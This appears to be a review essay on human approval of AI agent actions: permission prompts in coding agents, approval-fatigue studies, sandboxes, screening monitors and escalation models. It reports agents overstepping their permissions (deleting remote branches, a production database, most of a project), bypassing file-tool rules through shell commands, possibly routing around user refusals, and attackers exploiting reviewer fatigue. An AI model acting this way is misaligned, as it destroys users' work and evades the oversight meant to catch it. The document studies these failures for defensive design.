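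The project developed an overall measure of teamwork, the Human-Machine Performance Envelope, which combines physiological readings, questionnaires on topics such as trust and acceptance, and simulator data. Bonelli calls it a strong indicator of how well controllers and AI work together. But a controller who trusts the assistant too much could be relaxed and rate it highly, and traffic would run smoothly until the assistant made a serious mistake. Researchers need to test such a measure with planted errors before they treat a good score as evidence of good supervision.

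The project did not isolate the effect of the ownership display. The controllers' relatively clear sense of their responsibilities may have come from the columns, the yellow circles, the briefing or the simplicity of assigning whole flights. Veyrié and colleagues state that they did not measure the interface's effect on understanding, workload, situation awareness or trust. They propose comparing CODA with versions that stay in one mode.

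Such a comparison could include deliberate mistakes. CODA might propose to take over a speed change that the controller is using to keep two aircraft apart, and the researchers would record whether the controller stops the takeover in the approval and veto modes. A test with four controllers would have to show each of them about 100 mistakes across the two modes, by the calculation used for the MAUVE strikes. They would soon learn to expect errors, so a realistic test needs many more controllers.

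## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A programmer who works with an AI coding agent may have to approve a single command every few seconds, whereas the controllers in Madrid approved whole flights. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit a software project's files and run programs, then uses the results to choose its next step. It usually runs on the programmer's computer with the programmer's privileges, so a mistaken command can delete anything the programmer could.

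### How a prompt arises

The model cannot touch a file directly. It writes a request, and a surrounding program called the harness carries it out. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe the cycle:

1. The user opens the agent in a project folder and gives it a task.
2. The model requests an action, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).
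3. The harness checks the request against its rules, which may allow the action, refuse it or require the user's approval.
4. If the rules require approval, the harness shows a prompt and waits.
5. The harness carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which makes its next request.

Step 4 makes this cycle a form of approval, and a session can repeat it hundreds of times. The drawback, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, is that a user can't start a large task and walk away.

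Products differ in what triggers a prompt. Claude Code, the agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before every file write and every shell command. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules of six agents:

| Agent | Editing a file in the project | Using a file outside the project | Built-in rules for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 |
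| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | 122 |

The two middle columns apply only to the harness's own file tools. An agent can often reach the same files through a shell command, which the harness only checks by comparing its text with a list of patterns. A rule against the delete command `rm` doesn't stop a Python program that deletes the same file, so the user may see no prompt for an action they would have wanted to stop. Some harnesses also confine commands to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but files inside it remain exposed.

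### What the prompt shows

A prompt for a shell command typically shows the command but not what the command will change. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's agent, to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. Codex asked for permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for both words. The user had to read the code to find out that the script would change one word in one file.

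Short commands can be just as opaque. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

These are the implementation conflicts that Olson and Sarter's pilots found hard to detect, in which a correct goal is carried out the wrong way. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because the shell treats an unquoted tilde as shorthand for that directory. A user who knew the file had to be deleted would have had good reason to approve the command.

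### How much a "yes" gives away

Most agents let the user approve more than the action on the screen. The names of the options vary, but they amount to this:

| The user's choice | What it permits | When the agent next asks |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | This action | At the next action that needs approval |
| Allow for this session | All matching actions until the session ends | At the first action that doesn't match |
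| Don't ask again | All matching actions, possibly in later sessions too | At the first action that doesn't match |
| Allow everything | All actions | Never |

Only "allow once" is limited to an action the user has had a chance to inspect. The other approval options cover actions the agent hasn't proposed yet, and the pattern used to match them can be much broader than the user realises. In the Codex example, the prompt offered not to ask again for `sed -i`, a command that edits text files in place. That rule applied to any file, so a user who meant to permit one replacement would also have approved later edits to other files.

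Rules that allow a whole programming language are even broader. An agent that may run any Python program can write one that does almost anything, so allowing Python permits nearly as much as allowing everything.

Once the user has given a broad permission, they can control the actions it covers only by interrupting the agent. This is weaker than the veto in MAUVE, where a box announced each strike up to 30 seconds ahead. A coding agent with full permission doesn't wait between announcing a command and running it, so a deletion can finish before the user has read the line. Interrupting stops the rest of the work but doesn't undo what has already run. The user is more like Dekker and Woods's free-flight controllers, who had to notice without being prompted that something needed to be stopped.

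### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

Most requests are probably harmless, so neither figure shows that users are careless. The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% is also hard to interpret. Users may have stopped reading the prompts, the models may have improved, or newer users may bring different kinds of work. Standing permissions should raise the refusal rate, because users who exempt routine commands are then prompted about the more doubtful ones.

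In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that switched off prompts for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a language such as Python. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

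Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, suggests one reason. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Permission prompts concern execution, which users have mostly delegated. But plans may also be more likely to need changes than commands, and users may reject a plan just to adjust it, so the gap in rejection rates doesn't measure a difference in attention.

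Measuring attention requires planting errors, as Anthropic did in a study of 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. The testers thought they were in a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

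This is the clearest evidence of approval fatigue in agent use, and the sample is far larger than in any of the cockpit or air traffic experiments. Each tester met only one planted error and so couldn't learn to expect them. The result still has weaknesses. The testers worked in a test environment, where losing a file would not have mattered to them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the people who had reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with automatic screening, which it made the default for individual and team subscribers that August.

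Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the study provides only one of the two acceptance rates needed to assess whether reliance is calibrated. On the rough assumption that they refused 3% of harmless commands, like ordinary users, their sensitivity $d'$ in telling dangerous commands from harmless ones would be about 0.9 early in a session and 0.2 after 50 prompts, compared with 1.8 for the imaginary reviewer in the first section who read the proposals.

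### Habit and deadlines

Programmers' own accounts help explain their responses to permission prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 to see whether a broader group recognised the same patterns. They recruited people through professional contacts, Reddit and social media. Eight of the 115 said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, leaving 107 for the questions about prompts. Respondents could choose several answers about how they handle requests.

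| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Programmers described both habit and time pressure in the interviews. One had worried about permissions at first, then saw the same kinds of request again and again and "stopped caring". Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. A third, describing a job due in three hours, said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Rest might restore attention dulled by repeated prompts, but it wouldn't help a programmer facing a deadline.

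Most respondents say they save their attention for risky requests. This strategy is sensible if risky requests look risky, and a high overall approval rate would then be compatible with good oversight. The strategy fails for commands like `python3 setup.py`, which look the same whether the file is harmless or malicious. Anthropic's testers also mostly approved a plainly dangerous command, so people may not reject a request even when the danger is obvious.

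Nearly half the respondents said they read requests carefully, yet fewer than one in seven testers caught the dangerous command. These were different people in different settings, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But the survey measured what people believe about their own behaviour, and Salerno and colleagues think more than a third have probably become less careful. People with strong opinions about permissions may also have been more likely to volunteer.

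### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is the work that follows one instruction).

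Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy from approving each step to watching and intervening, which is closer to a veto. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and stresses that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

Interruptions alone can't settle this, because somebody who approves each action can say no at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. The fair comparison is between all interventions, refusals included. Suppose that a turn contains five prompts and the user refuses 3% of prompts, independently of one another. The chance of at least one refusal in the turn is

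$$1 - 0.97^5 \approx 14\%$$

That is more than the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupt. If these invented but plausible numbers were right, users would intervene less as they gain experience, even though they interrupt nearly twice as often. Anthropic hasn't published how often users refuse at each level of experience, which would show whether this happens.

The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In Claude's classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, which fits active supervision. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% came when users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The 9% figure counts an interruption to correct a mistake the same as one to run the tests by hand.

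Better data could distinguish monitoring from neglect:

| Evidence | If users are monitoring | If users have stopped supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions after a planted mistake | Much more common than after sound actions | No more common |
| Time between the mistake and the interruption | Short enough to limit the damage | Long, or no interruption at all |
| Time spent reviewing the finished work | Rises with the size and risk of the changes | Stays short whatever the changes |

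In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors and tracking review times. They also warn that these records amount to workplace surveillance and that an employer could use them to judge staff.

Some users probably monitor their agents closely and others very little, a difference that an average doesn't show. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents work, and 52.3% check the result at the end. But 40.2% sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring, and one interviewee simply hoped for a good result.

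Checking an agent's work at the end can be good oversight if every change is reversible, as edits to saved project files usually are, but it comes too late for a leaked password. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from other companies' agents appeared irreversible. At ten actions a turn, that would still be about one irreversible action every 12 or 13 turns.

### Permitted actions that nobody asked for

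A permission specifies what an agent may touch, and the user's instruction specifies what it should achieve, so an agent can stay within its permission and still do more than the user wanted. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and found extra files and a rewritten project introduction.

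Anthropic's internal incident log contains more serious cases. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project's history). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might have belonged to somebody else.

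A prompt for each command gives the user a chance to catch a coding agent overreaching, but a standing permission removes that chance. Narrower permissions help only in part, because the right scope depends on the task. For example, a user may want the agent to delete a branch during one task, but lose needed work if it does so during another.

Refusals have the reverse problem. After one interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Agents are designed to look for another route, which is often useful. If a user refuses to let the agent read a password file, it may be able to finish the task without the password. But the user may have meant that the agent should not use the password at all, and refusing one command doesn't make that clear.

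### 290 reports of damaged files

To study what happens when these controls fail, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the whole set, and reviewed its work.

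Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt did not give the user the information needed to judge the action. Six reports evidently involved both. Failures in the harness contributed to 218 reports and mistakes by the model to 168, and these categories also overlap. In 77 reports, the agent could use the shell to get around a rule on the file tools.

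A Cursor user disabled the safeguard against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of such losses with a known outcome, 40% were partly or wholly unrecoverable.

These reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than a lost paragraph, and they can't report damage they haven't noticed. A user who reads a prompt and stops a bad command usually has nothing to report, so the collection includes few cases of successful oversight. The researchers classed only 158 of the 290 reports as confirmed harm, with another 49 classed as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.

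For the same reason, the figure of 80 doesn't show how much riskier automatic approval is. Those 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts switched off. The similar percentages don't show that automatic approval makes no difference, because the reports cover 13 agents over two years and the 25% covers one agent in 2026. A fair comparison would need the rate of harm per session for each setting, on similar tasks.

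The reports also can't show that a prompt would have prevented the damage. If users catch as few dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did, most of the 80 cases would have ended the same way with prompts switched on. The reports do establish how the failures happen, particularly through the 31 uninformative prompts, which gave users formal authority over the action without letting them see what they were authorising.

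### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that badly designed prompts are only part of the problem, because supervising an agent erodes the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, and few of its requests need to be refused, so users rely on quick judgements. They also get less practice at the work itself and become worse at recognising when the agent has done it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that operators become less prepared to handle a machine's failures as the machine does more of the work.

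The best reply is that this is an argument against asking people to approve hundreds of commands, not against human oversight. In its February analysis, Anthropic holds that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. Users who approve commands with little scrutiny still reject 39% of plans. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found verified success in 15% when the user seemed expert at the task and 4% when the user seemed a novice. People evidently contribute something the agent lacks, and Douer and Meyer's model gives an operator a real share in the outcome under that condition. On this view, users are learning where their attention is useful.

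Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi anticipate part of this reply. They answer that people adapted to search engines because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. They accept that better tools would help, but point out that no interface can make up for a reviewer being exhausted or not understanding the work. So they also want employers to provide breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI.

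The evidence supports Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's claim about attention better than their claim about skill. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% happened within a single session, and a night's sleep might reverse it. Their evidence for lasting damage comes largely from programmers' own reports and from research into other tasks, such as a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Anthropic's comparison of experts and novices doesn't refute the claim about skill, because it rates each session separately and doesn't show whether the same person's expertise grows or fades. A researcher could test that claim by planting errors for the same programmers to find over many months, always early in the day, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who used agents less.

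Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a feedback loop that could affect the agents themselves even if users suffer no permanent loss of skill, though they have not observed it. Developers often train models on human feedback. If they count a tired user's approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next approval even less careful. Salerno and colleagues raise a similar concern about tools that learn a user's permissions from past decisions, since a repeated "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. Anthropic's 1,053 testers allowed the dangerous command 86% of the time, and a tool that learned from their decisions would have treated those approvals as a preference.

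## Approval designs meant to reduce overreliance

If users approve most of the dangerous commands they are shown, designers can either ask them to approve fewer actions or help them judge each request better. Sandboxes, automatic screening and limits on escalation reduce the number of requests. Forced pauses, editable plans and prompts that state consequences are meant to improve the decisions. Either approach reduces overreliance only if fewer wrong actions go ahead, and a design that only makes people reject more requests, right and wrong alike, does not solve the problem.

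### Sandboxes and the 84% figure

A sandbox replaces many small approvals with one large one. The user sets a boundary in advance, and the agent acts freely inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries for the shell commands that Claude Code runs:

- **Files.** Commands can change files in the project folder but not outside it.
- **Network.** Commands can reach the internet only through a separate program, which checks each destination against an approved list and asks the user about new ones.

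The file and network boundaries protect each other. An agent with open network access could send the user's private keys to a stranger, and an agent that could alter system files could escape the network restriction. The operating system enforces both boundaries, so they also apply to any program a command starts. For example, a Python script that would evade a rule against `rm` still can't delete a file outside the project.

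Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This figure measures how often people were interrupted, but Anthropic doesn't report how well its staff judged the remaining prompts or how often agents did damage inside the sandbox.

A large cut in prompts can leave the number of wrong approvals unchanged. Suppose that five of the 100 requests were dangerous and that all five would cross the boundary, which would put them among the 16 that still reach the user. If the user catches 14% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, about four of the five go ahead whether the user sees 16 prompts or 100. The user might read more carefully with fewer prompts, but that would need to be measured.

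A sandbox can still prevent harm without improving anyone's judgement, because it blocks some actions outright. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent with network access can leak any data it can read, and that one with write access to the project can damage the code. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands, not the agent's own file tools.

Users also have to draw the boundary in the right place. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Sixteen let users configure a boundary, and 15 asked for approval during the work. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a boundary that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task. They also point out that no product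 had a principled way to narrow the boundary again after "always allow" had widened it.

Anthropic's web version of Claude Code puts a narrow limit on one risky step, uploading code to a shared repository. The credentials for uploading stay outside the sandbox, and a separate program adds them only after checking that the agent is uploading to the agreed branch. The agent can't upload anywhere else, and the user doesn't have to approve each upload.

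### Automatic screening

A sandbox applies fixed rules, but many actions are acceptable in one task and harmful in another. Anthropic's "auto mode" therefore has a second language model judge individual actions in place of the user. Anthropic describes the process:

1. The harness allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project, which the user can review later.
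2. The screening model gives a quick yes-or-no verdict on everything else. Anthropic tuned this step to block when in doubt.
3. If the first verdict is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and may allow it.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. If it collects three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

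The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. Auto mode also suspends very broad standing permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program to run.

Anthropic ran the screening model on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that it had shown to its testers. The model blocked 937 of them (89%), against the testers' 14%. The published overlaps give the full breakdown:

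| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Screening blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Screening allowed | 6 | 110 |

Far fewer wrong actions would have gone ahead, but only because the model made the decisions. Adding the testers' refusals to the model's would have stopped 943 commands, an improvement of just 0.6 percentage points over the model alone. The testers were less likely to catch the commands that the model missed, refusing only 5% of them, compared with 15% of those it blocked. People might do better if they saw only the few doubtful cases, but this experiment didn't test that.

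The model did somewhat worse on mistakes that agents had actually made. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the model missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the model wrongly blocked 0.4%. The quick verdict alone would have missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. The second look therefore prevents most needless blocks but lets more bad actions through.

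In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a set of proposed changes doesn't necessarily authorise overwriting the project's history. Wang and colleagues argue that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable, because no model can recover an intention that the user never expressed, and these misses support their argument. The user knows what they meant, but may stop checking actions against it after dozens of approval prompts. One sensible compromise would be for the screening model to decide clear cases and ask the user only when it is unsure whether they consented.

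Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with screening. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and the systems may have flagged their sessions at different rates. In a separate test, an outside company hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read. No attack succeeded with screening on. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it, so there was almost nothing for screening to prevent.

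Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is reasonable given the 17% miss rate, if they read the approval requests more carefully than the testers did.

### Sending fewer actions to a tired reviewer

If people must review some actions, someone has to decide how many. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models an agent with a guard, a program that scores the risk of each action. The guard sends the riskier actions to a human reviewer, which is called escalation, and allows the rest.

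The reviewer in the model gets tired. After $\ell$ requests, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous one is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\; 1 - s \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before tiring. Each request beyond that lowers the catch rate by $s$, which Turan sets at 0.02, until the rate reaches a floor $r_{\min}$ of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 80% at the 35th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

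Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the guard is reasonably good at ranking them by risk. The table shows how many dangerous actions go ahead if the ones that reach the reviewer are spread evenly through the queue. The third column uses Turan's equation with a capacity of 25. The last column instead uses a rough version of Anthropic's results, in which the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts and then stays at 5%.

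| Actions escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Dangerous actions that go ahead: Turan's reviewer | Dangerous actions that go ahead: reviewer like Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| 40 | 8 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.4 | 9.2 |

With Turan's reviewer, escalating everything is worse than escalating 40 actions. The additional 60 requests contain only two dangerous actions, but the extra load lowers the average catch rate from 94% to 56%. Escalating only ten actions is worse still, because the guard lets six dangerous ones through without review.

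In Turan's own simulation, which used 125 deliberately difficult actions, escalating everything also let more dangerous actions through than escalating selectively. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% under full escalation. With a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72% and let 22% through, compared with 39% under full escalation.

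The model's main limit is that Turan did not fit it to data from human reviewers. Turan chose the equation and its values, and acknowledges that the harm from too much escalation follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. The simulation therefore can't show whether reviewers would accept fewer wrong actions in practice. The rest of the study didn't involve people either. To test whether reviewers agree about risk, Turan used language models given three different personalities, and found only moderate agreement among them.

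Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything. In the last column of the table, where reviewers miss most dangerous commands from the start, at least nine of the ten go ahead under every policy. Changing the number of escalations hardly helps such reviewers, so the guard has to block dangerous actions itself.

Attackers could also exploit fatigue by burying one harmful action among many routine requests. In Turan's simulation, escalating fewer routine actions kept the reviewer alert for longer but did not stop an attacker who sent enough routine requests.

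### Making people think before they accept

Researchers were trying to make each decision more careful before coding agents became common. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed an idea from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause can interrupt a doctor's first guess. They called such interruptions cognitive forcing functions and tested three:

- The person had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
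- The person answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- The person waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. They had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a similar-tasting replacement with less. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. In a comparison group, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately.

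| On questions where the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly suggested | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Got the whole answer right | 3% | 9% | 18% |

Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions about what to remove by 16 percentage points. For the whole answer, which included the replacement, acceptance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. None of the three versions of forcing was significantly better than the others. People without any AI did best on the questions where the AI was wrong, so forcing undid only part of the harm from its suggestions.

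Forcing made no significant difference to performance over all the questions. It helped on questions the AI got wrong, so it may have hurt slightly on questions the AI got right. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that participants removed the right ingredient on about 67% of the latter with forcing and 72% without it. If that difference is real, forcing reduced overreliance but also increased underreliance.

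The improvement also required more effort from users, who rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They rated these designs slightly lower on trust and on how much they would like to use the system, but not significantly. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose between designs by surveying its users could therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

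The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got the whole answer right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Later results with language-model agents are mixed. One experiment tested whether people would judge an agent's work more critically if they first had to work on its plan.

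### Approving a plan

Asking users to approve a plan is attractive because they can review many actions at once, before any damage is done. Users already reject far more of Claude Code's plans than of its commands. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied whether involving users at the planning stage improves results and calibrates their trust.

The 248 participants worked with an agent that first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers assigned them to four conditions:

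| | Agent carries out the plan by itself | User approves or changes each action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's plan stands** | No involvement | Approval of actions only |
| **User can edit the plan** | Involvement in the plan only | Involvement in both |

Users allowed to edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who supervised execution saw each proposed action before it ran. They could let it proceed, comment on it so that the agent would try again, or specify the action themselves.

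The six everyday tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent's original plans contained errors for the first three tasks and were correct for the last three. Some errors were easy to overlook. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so if a single step included both buying euros and selling dollars, the agent could leave out one of the transactions. Such a plan reads well and lists both transactions, so this is the same kind of problem as the implementation conflicts that pilots missed.

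After each stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan or the execution to produce a correct result. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant said yes to a correct result or no to a flawed one. Unlike a general trust questionnaire, this method measured trust in a particular output whose quality the researchers knew. But a participant who trusted every unedited plan would have been right half the time.

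Involvement helped users repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, so the agent could complete tasks more accurately and fewer wrong actions went through. But involvement at either stage did not improve the calibration of trust. Users who had worked on a plan were no better at telling whether it would succeed. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled users into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

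Involvement also had drawbacks. It was mentally demanding and made users less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, users made the plan worse, which is underreliance if the original plan was sound. He and colleagues conclude that designers should adapt the amount of involvement to the task and the user.

The choice of tasks limits what the experiment can show about wrong plans. People in a pilot study had rated the three tasks with flawed plans as riskier than the three with correct plans. If users treated the two sets differently, the reason could be the quality of the plan or the prospect of losing money. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5, an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be harder to spot in a plan.

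A plan lists what the agent will do, but it may not mention what the agent has to leave alone. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) had users specify the results instead. Someone postponing a meeting by a day might list the new calendar date as a desired outcome and an existing flight booking as protected. The screen shows both beside the current state of the applications, and a separate program, rather than the agent, checks the result. This could catch an agent that does more than the user wanted.

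In a study with 37 people, Yang and colleagues compared this design with a conversational interface while replaying the same execution in both. With this design, users felt more able to recover from errors and trusted the system more. Because the outcomes were identical, the study isolated the interface's effect on users' attitudes, but it couldn't show whether users would stop more wrong actions. Greater trust in a system that performs the same could even contribute to overreliance.

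### Showing what an action would complete

An agent may ask to do something that the user normally permits but that, combined with earlier steps, would break a restriction the user set at the start. An approval prompt that shows only the next action leaves out the information the user needs to notice the conflict.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested an approval prompt that shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact action, and a description of the combined effect of that action and the relevant earlier steps. The user can open the records behind the description. The prompt doesn't label the action as a violation, so the user still has to compare the effect with the instruction.

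Eighty volunteers reviewed requests from a simulated agent, with 20 people using each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. The last column shows the sensitivity $d'$ from the first section, calculated here from the two approval rates.

| Interface | Wrong requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
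| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 1.4 |
| Details, instruction and full history | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 1.6 |
| Same information, organised by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 1.8 |

Unlike most experiments on approval, this one gives acceptance rates for both wrong and sound requests. Acceptance of wrong requests fell by more than half between the first interface and the last, while acceptance of sound ones fell by about six percentage points. The rise in $d'$ shows that people became better at telling the two apart and didn't simply refuse more.

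Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing information. The evidence that organising it by consequence helps is weaker. It comes from comparing the last two rows, which contain the same facts. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the consequence prompt reduced wrong approvals by an estimated 7.9 points. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may be no benefit. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

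The better prompts also take twice as long as the simplest one. At the median times, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence prompt. Participants made only 12 decisions each, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would keep reading the prompts after 50. Half the requests were wrong, which gave people much more reason to look for problems than they would have at work. The design therefore makes most sense for the few requests that remain after a sandbox or screening has removed the routine ones.

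In the experiment, every description of a consequence was correct. In real use, a monitoring program would have to work out the consequences by tracing where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 120 violations. It identified 107, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A confident description that left out the real problem might make a user more willing to approve, which Hossain and colleagues say needs testing next.

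In a separate test, the monitor blocked actions without asking anyone. Violations that went ahead fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. These runs used different cases from the user study, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but automatic blocking again stopped many wrong actions without depending on anyone's attention.

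### How to audit an approval step

A design that worked in an experiment may not work for an organisation's own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for banks to describe and test the agents they use. One category is for agents that need a person's approval for every important action. To place an agent in this category, a bank would have to show from its records that people really review the requests. If the approvals are reflexive, the agent moves to a category with more autonomy, even if its settings still require approval. The category would thus reflect the reviewers' effective authority as well as their formal authority. The paper is a working draft and does not report any trial of the test on reviewers.

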